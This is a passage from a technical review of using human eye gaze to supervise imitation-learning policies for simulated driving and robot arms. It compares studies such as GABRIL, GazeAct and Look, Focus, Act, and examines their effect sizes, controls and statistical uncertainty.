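They used p = 0.7, so features at the center of gaze always stay on and features far from it stay on 30% of the time. When driving, the trained network multiplies each feature by its keep probability instead of switching features off at random. It therefore still needs a gaze map, which a second network predicts from the camera image.

The group recorded people driving in TORCS, a simulator of multi-lane highway driving, and trained its models on two tracks. *Utilizing Eye Gaze to Enhance the Generalization of Imitation Networks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the average steering errors in degrees. The last column is calculated from those errors.

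| Dropout guided by | Familiar tracks | New tracks | Shift-specific gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (uniform) | 2.90 | 5.58 | – |
| Recorded gaze | 2.82 | 4.00 | 1.50 |
| Predicted gaze | 2.84 | 4.27 | 1.25 |
| Fixed central spot | 2.84 | 4.67 | 0.85 |

Nearly all of the benefit appears on the new tracks, as one would expect if the network had stopped relying on roadside scenery. Predicted gaze also worked almost as well there as recorded gaze. But a fixed central spot, which requires no eye tracking, provides about two thirds of predicted gaze's gain specific to the new tracks. The true share could be higher, because Chen and colleagues chose the dropout rate that worked best with gaze, based partly on errors on the new tracks, and then used the same rate for the central spot.

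A lower steering error also doesn't guarantee better driving. When the networks drove on a new track, predicted gaze raised the share of successful overtakings from 67.6% to 88.9% and the average distance between infractions in traffic from 0.40 to 0.61 kilometers. Chen and colleagues don't report this test for the central spot, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required gaze.

### Training on two blurred copies

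Biswas and colleagues looked for a method that needs gaze only during training. Seven people wore an eye-tracking headset and drove in a virtual-reality version of CARLA, a city-driving simulator. The researchers kept 17 drives, about 70 minutes in total, after excluding those cut short by motion sickness or spoiled by recording errors. They discarded the saccades and combined the fixations from a 15-second window into one map per frame. Cars can move a long way in 15 seconds, so a map may still mark a place where a car used to be.

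For each frame x, they made two altered copies. In x⁺, they blurred the regions the driver had ignored, and in x⁻, the regions the driver had looked at. They then trained the network with a triplet loss:

L_triplet = max(0, d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + α)

Here d is the distance between the network's internal features for two images, and α is a margin. Suppose α is 1, blurring the ignored regions moves the features by 0.8, and blurring the watched regions moves them by 0.5. The loss is then 0.8 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.3. If training changes the distances to 0.2 and 1.4, the sum is −0.2 and the loss is zero. Blurring the ignored regions now changes the features much less than blurring the watched regions.

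This loss has two advantages over an attention-alignment loss. It tests what the features depend on, not just where activity is strong. It also stops penalizing the network once the margin is reached, so the network doesn't have to copy every stray glance. But it doesn't test the driving decision, which later layers make, and blurring leaves some confounders intact, such as overall lighting.

Biswas and colleagues used the loss to fine-tune Learning by Cheating, adding it to the model's usual driving loss with a weight of 0.1. They tested the fine-tuned models on 36 simulated routes in six towns, two of which were not in the training data. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each infraction, so a perfect score is 100. In the longer version of their paper, they also measured how much the model's saliency map overlaps with human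 gaze, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Fine-tuning | Driving score | Overlap with human gaze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.01 | 0.13 |
| Human drives, gaze loss only | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Human drives, driving and gaze losses | 4.82 | 0.19 |
| Human and autopilot drives, driving loss only | 7.81 | 0.12 |
| Human and autopilot drives, driving and gaze losses | 9.61 | 0.18 |
| Autopilot drives with synthetic gaze, both losses | 10.76 | 0.13 |

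The fairest test of gaze compares the two models trained on the same mixture of human and autopilot drives, one with gaze and one without. Gaze raises the score from 7.81 to 9.61. This is encouraging, but 36 routes provide only slim evidence, and both models still drive badly. The results also combine familiar and new towns, so they don't show how much gaze helps in new towns alone.

The best driving model was trained on synthetic gaze. A simple program selected gaze targets from the simulator's list of objects, usually prioritizing the vehicle ahead, then pedestrians, stop signs and traffic lights. This suggests that marking relevant objects can work at least as well as recording human gaze. However, the synthetic-gaze model also learned from different drives, and the group doesn't report how well a model trained on those drives without gaze would have performed.

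The table also shows that models that match human gaze more closely don't necessarily drive better. The model with the closest match drove worst, which is unsurprising because nothing in its fine-tuning rewarded good driving. The stronger evidence is that the best-driving model matched human gaze no better than the original model did. The published 2024 abstract omits both models, and in the two fine-tuned models it does report, gaze overlap and driving score rise together.

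### GABRIL on seen and unseen routes

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested GABRIL, their penalty on activity away from the driver's gaze, in CARLA as well as in Atari games. They picked 10 of the 44 driving tasks in the Bench2Drive benchmark that seemed most likely to cause causal confusion, and recorded 20 demonstrations of each, for a total of 71 minutes of driving. They trained one model per method and tested it on routes from the recordings and on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting.

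GABRIL improved on behavior cloning by 8.2% on the seen routes and 8.5% on the unseen ones, a difference of only 0.3 percentage points. Taken at face value, these results mean that gaze improved the model's driving overall but did not specifically help it handle new weather and lighting.

The test was too small to establish this firmly. If the standard deviation of scores between routes is 30 points, an average over 40 routes has a standard error of about 4.7 points. With 40 routes in each condition, the shift-specific gain would have a standard error of about 9.5 points, so the result is compatible with either a substantial benefit or substantial harm. Training only one model per method adds uncertainty.

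New weather may also be a poor test of causal confusion, because a model that relies on the dashboard brake light will fail in any weather, even on a road it has seen. Some of the 8.2% gain on seen routes could therefore come from reduced causal confusion. A better test would break the suspected correlation, for example by having opposing traffic move while the light stays red.

In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' CARLA tests, the blurred-copies method came second. The paper claims that GABRIL improved performance by 76% more than this runner-up did, which implies that the runner-up gained a little under 5%. In the Atari games, the blurred-copies method had gained only 1.3% in the normal versions and 0.6% in the confounded ones. Neither the CARLA comparison nor the Atari one included a central spot.

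### FocusDrive's two sets of scores

Recent work has moved from small networks to vision-language models that write out some reasoning before planning a path. *FocusDrive* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of model for two separate tasks, predicting drivers' gaze and planning where to drive.

The gaze model learned from recorded gaze in a collection that includes DR(eye)VE and BDD-A. In safety-critical scenes, its maps have a correlation of 0.670 with human gaze maps. The previous best model, described in *From Scene to Object* (Ke, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), scored 0.618, and its maps looked authentic to 88% of human evaluators. These results are good for gaze prediction, but they don't measure driving performance.

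The planner's training data includes saliency annotations, which mark important objects, rather than recorded gaze. Software and another AI model proposed the objects, and one person reviewed the proposals and marked the final locations by hand. The annotations cover 13.1% of the training scenes. In those scenes, the planner learns to name the object, point to its image patch, state what the car should do, and then give the path. The comparison model reasons only in text.

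On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second driving plans from 0 to 100 for safety, comfort and progress, FocusDrive scored 88.9 and the text-only planner scored 87.6. After further training by reinforcement learning, the scores were 91.1 and 90.2. A version that wrote the important object's location as ordinary coordinates scored 88.2, so locating the object explains only part of the 1.3-point gain before reinforcement learning. The rest came from pointing to image patches and from extra training at linking objects to patches.

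Even the smaller gain may not come from better use of the marked object. The correct plan involves slowing down in 89.2% of the annotated scenes, so learning when to name an object is close to learning when to brake. Liu, Ke and colleagues report no version with random or purely machine-chosen locations, which would have helped separate the two skills. NAVSIM replays recorded traffic that doesn't react to the car, and they did not test the planner under deliberately changed conditions.

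### A planner with "gaze" but no eye data

The "gaze" in *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes from the planner's own proposed paths, not from human eye data. The planner proposes 64 paths, projects each one into the camera images, and processes in detail only the parts of the images that the path crosses. It then refines the paths and picks the best. People tend to look at the road they are about to steer into, so the projected path is a substitute for one common pattern of human gaze.

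Their control experiments are more thorough than those in most gaze studies. On NAVSIM, the planner scored 88.2 without the detailed look and 94.2 with the path-based version. Looking at everything in detail gave 90.2, and looking at the same number of random regions gave 83.2, so the choice of region clearly matters. Comparing only with random regions would overstate the benefit, because the path-based version beats them by 11 points but beats having no detailed look by only 6.

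GGDriver scores higher than FocusDrive (94.2 against 91.1), but it uses four cameras where FocusDrive uses one, and the two planners differ in many other ways, so the scores don't show that a projected path is a better guide than human judgment. A direct test would be to train the same planner once on recorded gaze and once on projected paths. Human gaze might add most where the path is a poor guide, such as when a child runs toward the road from between parked cars. GGDriver's only information about anything that lies off all of its proposed paths comes from a coarse summary of the scene.

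## Robot arms trained to attend where their operators looked

A robot arm's policy can learn where an object usually sits instead of learning to locate it. If the cup stood to the left of the plate in most demonstrations, the policy can succeed by reaching left, and it will keep reaching left after someone moves the cup. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, swapped the requested object with another in simulated scenes. Five of the six vision-language-action models (VLAs) they tested then closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object used to be.

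An operator's gaze might help, because people usually look at the cup before they reach for it. Two 2026 studies from the University of Hong Kong tested this with the alignment loss described earlier, which penalizes a VLA when its attention over the image patches differs from a gaze map. The March study used gaze predicted by a network, while the October study, GazeAct, recorded the robot operators' gaze. Both mainly trained models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 in the March study and its successor π0.5 in GazeAct.

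### Predicted gaze in simulation

In March, Pani and Yang had no robot demonstrations with recorded gaze, so they ran existing demonstration videos through a network that predicts where people look in first-person video, and used its heatmaps as training targets. To check the heatmaps, they recorded the gaze of people watching some of the simulated tasks. The 32 regions people looked at most overlapped well with the network's top 32, with 68.6% of the regions in either set appearing in both.

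Their main test was LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. In its Spatial suite, the robot must pick up a black bowl from one of ten places and put it on a plate. Gaze supervision raised the success rate from 85.9% to 95.5%. Just over half of this gain came from the task in which the bowl starts next to the plate. Success on that task rose from 50% to 100%. Gaze supervision made no difference in four tasks and lowered success by 7 to 9 percentage points in two.

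The gains on a physical robot were similar in size. The success rate rose from 32% to 44% for placing a cube on a plate, from 64% to 72% for putting a cup in a container, and from 30% to 40% for putting away several cups. If each policy had 50 trials per task, each difference would have a standard error of 9 or 10 points, so these results are encouraging but weak evidence on their own.

Pani and Yang also tested the simulated policies under changed lighting and with noise added to the camera images. They conclude that gaze supervision helps even more under these conditions. The table shows the gains in percentage points. The gains under changed lighting and noise are calculated from Pani and Yang's success rates.

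| LIBERO suite | Gain, unchanged | Gain, new lighting | Gain, camera noise | Shift-specific gain, lighting | Shift-specific gain, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 9.6 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 2.3 | −0.4 |
| Object | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Goal | 8.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The average shift-specific gain is small, at 2.0 points for lighting and 0.9 for noise. If each success rate comes from 500 simulated trials, as is usual for a LIBERO suite, a single shift-specific gain would have a standard error of about 3 points.

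The ceiling problem described earlier also applies, since the policy without gaze already succeeded 91.7% of the time on the unchanged Object suite. The result reverses if we instead measure the share of failures that gaze removes. On the Spatial suite, gaze removed 68% of failures in normal light and 52% in changed light, and the share also falls in the other five comparisons. Because the direction of the result depends on the measure, it is poor evidence that gaze gives special protection against changed conditions.

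Pani and Yang ran two further tests on the Spatial suite. When they reworded the instructions, replacing "pick" with verbs such as "grab" or "lift", the gain from gaze rose to 10.8 points, a shift-specific gain of 1.2. When they blanked out one of the cameras, the gain fell to 8.0 points, a shift-specific gain of −1.6. Blanking out the camera reduced both policies' performance far more than any other change did.

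The choice of gaze predictor mattered much more. With DeepGaze, an older network that predicts where people look in still pictures, the success rate was 86.3%, almost the same as with no gaze. This fits the argument that where people look in pictures is a poor guide to where they look during a task. But fine-tuning the better predictor on gaze recorded for these simulated tasks didn't help. The fine-tuned version scored 94.8%, slightly below the original's 95.5%, though there was little room for improvement.

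### Recording 20 operators

For *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected the data that the March study lacked. Twenty people each demonstrated 40 tasks 15 times, producing 12,000 demonstrations averaging about 30 seconds, or roughly 100 hours in total. The tasks include putting a pill in a case, opening a rice cooker and hammering a nail.

The operators controlled a two-armed robot while watching its camera feed on a screen with a built-in eye tracker, which recorded their gaze 300 times a second. Because they looked at the robot's camera images, each gaze point is already a position in an image that the policy will receive as input. Gaze recorded with glasses or in a person's own field of view would first have to be mapped onto those images. However, people may look at different things on a screen than they would through a headset or when using their own hands.

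The robot has three cameras, one fixed above the table and one on each wrist. The operator could switch between cameras but saw only one view at a time, while the policy receives all three images at once. A gaze point recorded on one image therefore has to be mapped onto the other two.

### Moving a gaze point between cameras

A gaze point alone doesn't determine where the same object appears in another picture, because the answer depends on how far away the object is. For two identical cameras that face the same way, side by side, the position shifts by

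shift = focal length × distance between the cameras / distance to the object

With a focal length of 500 pixels and cameras 10 centimeters apart, an object 50 centimeters away that is centered in one picture appears 100 pixels off center in the other. At 25 centimeters, it appears 200 pixels off center. Wrist cameras also turn and tilt as the arm moves, so the real calculation has to account for rotation.

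GazeAct first measures each camera's optics and position with a chessboard pattern. It then uses the depth at the gaze point to locate that point in 3D and projects it into the other cameras' images. Errors in the depth reading or the wrist position can put the projected point off the object, so GazeAct searches nearby for image details that match those around the original gaze point and corrects the projected point if it finds reliable matches.

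To check the result, a person marked the correct position by hand in 300 frames. Geometry alone missed by an average of 2.57 patches, and the two steps together missed by 1.36. If the pictures have 16 patches on each side, as in the March study, an error of 1.36 patches is about a twelfth of the picture's width. This is accurate enough to indicate a cup, but perhaps not its handle.

Often there is no match, for example because an arm blocks the view or the other camera points elsewhere. Across five tasks, the transfer worked for 71.0% of targets in the right wrist camera and 79.4% in the left. For the rest, the method substitutes a spot in the center of the image, which contains no information about where the operator looked. Pani and colleagues could have skipped the penalty for those images instead, but they don't report trying this.

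The loss acts on the same layer as in March, the last one that combines the images with the instruction. It compares the model's attention with the gaze map separately for each camera. Both maps sum to one within each image, so the loss treats the camera the operator was watching the same as the two they were ignoring. The training therefore doesn't use the operator's choice of camera, which is a clear sign of which image mattered at that moment.

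Better attention in this layer also doesn't guarantee a better movement, because information can reach the arm by other routes. Zhang and colleagues found that when an object was moved, π0.5's attention followed it to its new place, but the arm usually went to the old one.

### Equal gains in familiar and changed scenes

Pani and colleagues tested π0.5 with and without gaze supervision on 18 of the tasks. They ran each policy through 50 standard trials per task, set up as in the demonstrations, and 50 in changed scenes, for 3,600 trials in all. In the cup task, for example, they moved the cup and plate to new positions, changed the appearance of nearby objects, or added objects that the policy had never seen.

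| Training | Standard trials | Changed scenes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without gaze | 55.8% | 40.3% | 15.5 |
| With gaze | 66.8% | 50.3% | 16.5 |
| Gain | 11.0 | 10.0 | |

Gaze supervision made the robot clearly better at its tasks, but changing the scenes still lowered its performance as much as before (a shift-specific gain of −1.0).

This estimate is much more precise than those from the driving studies. If the trials are independent, its standard error is about 3.3 points, so the results would be consistent with a true value between roughly −7 and 5, but not with a large protective effect. The 18 tasks were also evenly split. Gaze added more successes in the changed scenes in eight tasks, more in the standard trials in eight, and the same number in both in two.

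Pani and colleagues average the results for different kinds of changes into one figure, so a benefit for one kind may have canceled out a cost for another. Moving the cup tests whether the policy can locate it, while adding an unfamiliar object tests whether the policy can ignore a distraction. Gaze seems more likely to help with distractions, since operators rarely look at irrelevant objects.

The results are also more consistent than one would expect. The policy without gaze doesn't win any of the 36 comparisons, counting standard and changed scenes separately. If gaze helped equally in every task and the trials were independent, that policy should have won three or four by chance. Starting both policies from the same object positions would make the comparisons more consistent, and this may have been done, but the paper doesn't report it. It also doesn't report whether the people who judged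 success knew which policy was running.

### What the substitutes rule out

For six of the tasks, Pani and colleagues kept the same loss but replaced the recorded gaze with other targets, a kind of control that GABRIL and most of the driving studies lacked. The success rates combine standard trials with trials in changed scenes.

| Target for the model's attention | Success | Difference from no loss |
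|---|---|---|
| No attention loss | 59.5% | – |
| Uniform map | 49.5% | −10.0 |
| Central spot | 55.5% | −4.0 |
| Machine-predicted gaze | 67.2% | 7.7 |
| Recorded gaze | 73.5% | 14.0 |

These results rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that any extra penalty on attention would help. A uniform map and a central spot both did harm here. The uniform map also did harm in the March study, where it cut success on LIBERO-Spatial from 85.9% to 57.1%. But in the driving study with gaze-guided dropout, a central spot provided much of the benefit, probably because drivers mostly look near the middle of the picture, while a cup can be anywhere on a table.

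The central spot's poor result also suggests that the fallback in the camera transfer hurt performance. Recorded gaze improved performance even though many of its wrist-camera targets were central spots, so a better transfer method might increase the gain.

Predicted gaze is the most demanding comparison among the substitutes, and it achieved 55% of the gain from recorded gaze. It comes from the same prediction network as in the March study, so GazeAct also compares the older method with the newer one. Recorded gaze did better on all six tasks, by 4 to 10 points. With 600 trials per method, the average difference of 6.3 points has a standard error of about 2.6, so it is probably not just chance variation between trials. The prediction network was itself trained on human gaze, so the comparison shows what recording these operators adds to a general model of where people look. It doesn't show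 whether any human gaze is necessary.

A computer-generated outline of the object named in the instruction would test that more directly, but neither study reports trying one.

Another missing control is real gaze shuffled between scenes. The uniform and central maps differ from human gaze in shape and movement as well as in content. A shuffled map would come from a different demonstration but keep the compact spots, typical positions and speed of human gaze. If the policy still improved with maps shuffled within a task, then knowing roughly where people tend to look during that task would be enough. If the improvement disappeared, it would have to come from the link between the gaze and the particular scene, which is what gaze supervision is supposed to provide.

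Results on the six tasks may also overstate the benefit of recorded gaze, since its average gain is 14.0 points on them and 8.8 on the other twelve. The results for the substitutes combine both kinds of trials, so a shift-specific gain cannot be calculated for any substitute.

### Why only a weak penalty helps

Both studies tried the same three values of λ, the weight of the gaze penalty. On GazeAct's six tasks, success was 59.5% without the penalty, 73.5% with λ = 0.001, 58.0% with 0.01 and 38.0% with 10. The March study had found the same pattern in simulation.

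A tenfold increase in the push toward human-like attention eliminated the whole benefit. If the policy had improved because it attended more like a person, one would expect a somewhat stronger push to help more, at least until its attention matched the person's. There are two plausible reasons for this result, and they have different implications.

One possible explanation is that the gaze maps contain errors, such as stray glances, misplaced transfers and central spots where the transfer failed. With a small weight, the policy can ignore these errors when they conflict with the demonstrated movements, but a larger weight forces it to copy them. If so, cleaner maps would allow a larger weight and might produce a larger gain.

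The other is that the gaze penalty competes with learning the movements. Suppose the divergence between the two maps is 2 and the action loss has fallen to 0.02. With λ = 0.001, the gaze penalty adds 0.002, a tenth of the action loss. With λ = 0.01, it adds 0.02, as much as the action loss, and with λ = 10, it adds 20, which is nearly all of the total loss. If so, even perfect gaze maps would do harm at the larger weights.

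Measuring how closely the model's attention matches human gaze at each weight would help distinguish these explanations. In March, Pani and Yang measured this overlap for only one gaze-trained model, their main one. The ten patches it attended to most contained 51% of the predicted gaze, compared with 19% for the model without gaze supervision. If the overlap were much higher at λ = 0.01 while success was back at the baseline, closer imitation of human attention would not explain the robot's improvement.

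The search over weights was also coarse. The best value was the smallest tested, so an even smaller one might work better, and nothing between 0.01 and 10 was tried. Choosing the best of three results can also exaggerate a benefit. This is less of a concern for GazeAct than for the March study, because the earlier results had already pointed to 0.001. But Pani and colleagues don't report tuning the weight separately for the substitutes, and a central spot might do less harm with a smaller weight.

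### The same loss in another laboratory

At Tsinghua University, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the March study's loss in *Gaze Prompts*. They used π0 and the original weight, but replaced predicted gaze with gaze recorded by a virtual-reality headset during 1,200 demonstrations. Average success across six real tasks, with 50 trials each, rose from 26.3% to 33.3%.

The average combines large gains and large losses. Success rose by 10 to 26 points on four tasks, but fell from 16% to 8% at clearing a table and from 42% to 20% at folding a towel. Those two tasks have the longest demonstrations, at 35 to 40 seconds, but length doesn't obviously explain the losses, since gaze helped on every task in GazeAct, where demonstrations averaged 30 seconds. The weight may not have suited these tasks. The consistent improvement in GazeAct did not carry over to a different robot and recording setup.

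Zhou and colleagues got much better results by drawing a crosshair on the camera image at the gaze point, which raised average success to 56.0%. A small network predicts the gaze point when the robot runs on its own, so this method depends on gaze during use as well as in training.

They also compared crosshairs in a task where the robot had to catch a rolling ball. It succeeded 14% of the time without a crosshair, 10% with one in a random place, and 12% with one on the ball, so marking the ball didn't help. A crosshair on the ball's calculated future position gave 38%, and one on predicted human gaze gave 52%. The operators had looked near where they would meet the ball almost a second before their arm started to move, so in this task gaze contained information about what would happen next that an outline of the object would not provide. But the difference between 52% and 38% could be due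 to chance, so a simple calculation of the ball's path may be nearly as good.

### One training run per policy

Zhou and colleagues state that each of their results comes from one training run. GazeAct doesn't report repeated runs either. Its 95% confidence intervals account for chance variation between trials of a trained policy, but not for differences between training runs. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) explains the same limitation in its own robot experiments.

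Those differences can be large. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) describes four copies of a smaller VLA trained on the same 200 demonstrations, with only the random seed changed. Each copy was given ten trials, and the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of them. Details of the training method can matter even more. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 to put a ball in a basket in two ways. Training small add-on modules gave a 4% success rate, while training the whole part of the model that produces movements gave 65%.

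How much this weakens GazeAct's results depends on how many policies it trained, which the paper leaves unclear. If each task had its own policy, lucky and unlucky runs would mostly cancel out over the 18 tasks, and the 10.5-point gain across all trials would be convincing. If one policy per method performed all the tasks, a single lucky run could have raised all 18 results. OpenVLA, an older VLA, also improved with gaze, from 45.2% to 55.7% over six tasks, so a lucky run is less likely to be the full explanation.

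### Low starting points on LIBERO

Pani and colleagues also tested GazeAct's method on LIBERO-Spatial, the suite used in the March study. Gaze raised the newer policy's success rate from 57.9% to 69.6%, still far below the 85.9% that the older policy reached without gaze. The gaze data came from people who watched the demonstrations from a single camera view, and the policy may also have had only that view.

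The scores support this explanation. On each of the ten tasks, GazeAct's baseline scores only 1.3 to 2.0 points higher than the March baseline does with one camera blanked out. Two separately trained policies would normally differ by more than that by chance, so the two tests are probably more closely related than their descriptions suggest.

Both baselines are low by current standards. *Beyond Which* (2026) lists LIBERO-Spatial scores of 96.8% for π0 without gaze, 98.8% for π0.5 and 99.6% for the best model. In the March study, π0 reached only 95.5% with gaze supervision. Gaze supervision also raised OpenVLA from 76.0% to 82.2%, still below its published score of 84.7% without gaze. In Atari, the CGL gaze loss likewise seemed to help mainly where ordinary cloning had trained badly. Gaze may speed up learning for a policy with too little training or a poor setup, and add little to one that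 has already learned the task well.

LIBERO's standard tasks can no longer settle whether gaze supervision helps, because there is almost no room for improvement. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, tested six released robot models and found average success rates between 96.5% and 98.1%. They also ran the models on LIBERO-Plus, a harder version with deliberate changes to the scenes. Without any gaze training, the models still averaged 95.4% when the lighting changed, but only 58.3% when the camera moved and 60.4% when the robot changed. Camera and robot changes would be a better test of gaze supervision, but neither Hong Kong study reports results for them.

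## Robots that see in detail only where a person would look

With an attention penalty, the policy still receives the whole camera image, so the rest of the table can affect how the arm moves. Other researchers have used gaze to change the image itself, by cropping out, coarsening or scrambling the parts a person wouldn't look at.

In its simplest form, such a policy computes its action as

a = π( crop(o, g(o)), q )

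Here o is the camera image, g is a network that predicts where a person would look in it, and q is the robot's joint positions. Suppose someone puts a toy on the table, outside the crop. A penalty would leave faint activity from the toy that later layers could amplify, but with a crop the toy's pixels never reach π. The toy can change the action only by changing g(o), the predicted gaze point. If the gaze point doesn't change, the robot moves exactly as before. A crop therefore provides the robustness that GABRIL's proposition describes, without assuming that a gaze map contains everything the policy uses.

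The gaze predictor is then the weak point, because it still receives the whole image and learned from a limited set of recordings. If the toy draws the predicted gaze away from the cup, the policy's input no longer includes the cup, whereas a policy trained with a penalty could still find it. The crop also keeps anything misleading on or near the cup, such as a reflection.

### Finer detail as a separate benefit

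Cameras record far more pixels than most policies can process, so a crop also shows small objects in finer detail. A robot that crops its images may therefore succeed more often without getting better at ignoring distractions.

In *FoveaVLA*, Chen, Zha and colleagues (2026) tested how much detail helps by adding close-up crops to the full camera view. The crops came from annotated regions where the gripper was about to act, not from eye tracking. With two color cameras, the robot succeeded in 25.0% of 48 trials without crops, 31.3% when it also learned to predict the region, and 66.7% when it received the crops. Predicting the region therefore added 6 points, and seeing it up close added another 35. The crops added 33 points in uncluttered pick-and-place and 25 with distractors, so there was no sign that they helped more in clutter. But each of these suites had only 12 trials, and the uncluttered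 score reached 100%, so its gain could not have been larger.

In 2020, Kim, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi at the University of Tokyo began building robots that use gaze to crop their camera images. *Enhancing Reusability of Learned Skills for Robot Manipulation via Gaze and Bottleneck* (2025) credits the early work with making robots more robust by disregarding irrelevant objects. The Tokyo group's next robot threaded needles. Its operator wore a headset that displayed the robot's camera images and tracked the operator's eyes, and a network learned to predict the operator's gaze point. The robot used a low-resolution view of the whole scene for fast reaching and a full-resolution crop around the predicted gaze point for slow, precise movements.

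The robot threaded the needle in 13 of 16 trials. With only the shrunken view it succeeded in 2, and with full-resolution images of the whole scene it could not pick up the thread. It also failed to pick up the thread when the fast movements relied on the crop alone, so it needed to see the surroundings to get its hand to the right area. These trials varied the needle's position but added no distractors, so they are evidence about precision but not about confounders.

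### Spending 20 tokens around the gaze point

In *Look, Focus, Act*, Chuang, Zou and colleagues (2025) built this idea into a vision transformer. Their robot has two arms for manipulation and a third that carries a stereo camera and imitates the operator's head movements. The operator wore a virtual-reality headset with an eye tracker and demonstrated six simulated tasks 100 times each, and two tasks on a physical robot 60 and 78 times.

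In this study, the ordinary fine grid has 18 by 18 equal patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 324 tokens. The foveated version has 20. It shifts the image to center the gaze point, places small patches there, and surrounds them with rings of larger ones. It then shrinks the larger patches to the size of the central ones. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels, for example, would keep one sixteenth of its pixels. The policy can still detect that something is in an outer patch, but it gets little detail about it.

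Self-attention compares every token with every other, so going from 324 tokens to 20 reduces the number of pairs from about 105,000 to 400. Much of a transformer's computation is done once per token, so the total falls less, by 94% in the image encoder. Compared with the fine grid, foveation cut the time for a training step from 833 milliseconds to between 108 and 124, and the time to produce a batch of action sequences from 335 milliseconds to between 88 and 106. These times are for batches of 64 images, and a robot processing one image at a time might save less.

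The speedup comes from using fewer tokens rather than from gaze, since a coarse uniform grid of 20 large patches was just as fast. Gaze determines where the 20 tokens go, so the coarse grid is a useful control.

Chuang and colleagues predicted gaze in two ways. In the two-stage policy, a separate network produces a heatmap from a small version of the whole image and reduces it to one point. That network learns from recorded gaze and stays fixed while the policy trains. The end-to-end policy predicts where to look next along with the arm's next actions, and the next image is most detailed at that point. The policy starts by looking at the center of the image.

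### Distractors and the wrong gaze point

The table gives average success rates, in percent, across the six simulated tasks. In the distractor trials, small objects of various colors and shapes lay near the ones the robot had to handle. Half of the policies started with an untrained image encoder, and half with an encoder pretrained to reconstruct partly hidden images.

| Policy | Untrained encoder, standard | Untrained encoder, distractors | Pretrained encoder, standard | Pretrained encoder, distractors |
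|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine grid, 324 tokens | 45.5 | 30.0 | 69.5 | 45.3 |
| Coarse grid, 20 tokens | 52.2 | 37.3 | 66.3 | 36.0 |
| Foveated, two-stage gaze | 67.7 | 49.0 | 73.8 | 50.5 |
| Foveated, end-to-end gaze | 51.0 | 48.0 | 62.7 | 50.2 |

The two-stage policy has the highest average in every column, but distractors hurt it about as much as they hurt the fine grid. Its shift-specific gain over the fine grid is −3.2 points with an untrained encoder and 0.8 points with a pretrained one. The end-to-end policy is often worse in familiar scenes, but distractors hurt it much less, and its shift-specific gains are 12.5 and 11.7 points.

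Chuang and colleagues explain that distractors can pull the two-stage policy's predicted gaze off target. In a test-tube pouring task, distractors lowered that policy's success rate from 92% to 30% with a pretrained encoder, while the end-to-end policy's fell from 80% to 46%. The end-to-end policy may be harder to distract because it chooses its next gaze point from an image that is already coarse away from the current one. That coarseness would also explain its worst result, in a task where the robot has to look from a package to a small hook at the edge of its view. The end-to-end policy often failed to find the hook and succeeded in 30% of standard trials, compared with 68% for the fine grid.

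Several details make the benefit of foveation uncertain. Unlike the uniform policies, the foveated ones receive the predicted gaze coordinates as an input, and those coordinates alone may help the robot find the object. Chuang and colleagues also tested each simulated policy at ten points during training and reported the best result, which inflates all the scores. Even without this inflation, the end-to-end policy's shift-specific gain of 11.7 points would have a standard error of about 5 points. They did not test a fovea fixed at the center of the image, which would be a demanding control because the camera arm already imitates the operator's head and probably keeps important objects near the middle.

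The differences were smaller on the physical robot. Averaged over dropping a ball into a toy hoop and inserting a toothbrush into a hole, the fine grid's success rate fell from 44% to 33% when distractors were added, and the two-stage policy's fell from 40% to 35%. The two-stage policy therefore lost 6 points less, with a standard error of about 9 points on that difference.

Chuang and colleagues' foveated policies also remained sensitive to lighting, even though training on the physical robot's images included random blurring and color changes. Standard pretrained encoders expect uniform patches, so the team had to pretrain its own, using only 60,000 images. Better pretraining might help, but better gaze prediction probably wouldn't, since a change in lighting also alters the pixels at the gaze point.

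### How the demonstration device changes gaze

All these methods assume that people look at the right things while demonstrating. Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues at Toyota (2025) tested whether this depends on the equipment. Their paper, *Where Do We Look When We Teach?*, is an earlier version of their study of people demonstrating to robots.

Eight people picked up a fork or spoon and put it in a cup or on a knife rest, using four devices that made them progressively more like a robot:

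- **Natural handling:** They used their own hands and wore eye-tracking glasses.
- **Handheld gripper:** They held a robot's two-fingered gripper.
- **Hand-guided arm:** They moved a robot arm directly, with its gripper doing the work.
- **Leader-follower teleoperation:** They moved one arm while a second arm copied it at a distance, with a delay and no sense of touch.

Participants completed eight trials per device, then repeated them after being told where to look. For each trial, the researchers compared the average distance from the person's gaze to the relevant object with the average distance to the hand or gripper. The relevant object was the fork or spoon before the grasp and the cup or knife rest afterward.

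People looked at the relevant object most reliably when using their own hands, followed by the handheld gripper, the hand-guided arm and teleoperation. Telling them where to look helped with most devices, but teleoperation still didn't match natural handling. The work also became slower and harder in that order. In the recordings later used for training, picking up the fork took 0.9 seconds by hand and 5.2 seconds by teleoperation. Workload ratings on a standard 100-point scale rose by about 10 points from hands to the gripper, another 20 to the hand-guided arm and another 20 to teleoperation.

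Another eight people used their own hands but, in some trials, saw the scene through a headset. The headset made little difference to where they looked when it showed their usual viewpoint. A view from above drew their gaze away from the relevant object, but this effect disappeared once they were told where to look.

### Training the same robot on each kind of gaze

Ishida and colleagues then tested how these differences affect a policy. They recorded 40 new demonstrations with each device and trained a separate gaze predictor on each set. Every policy learned its movements from the same 40 teleoperated demonstrations, so only the gaze differed.

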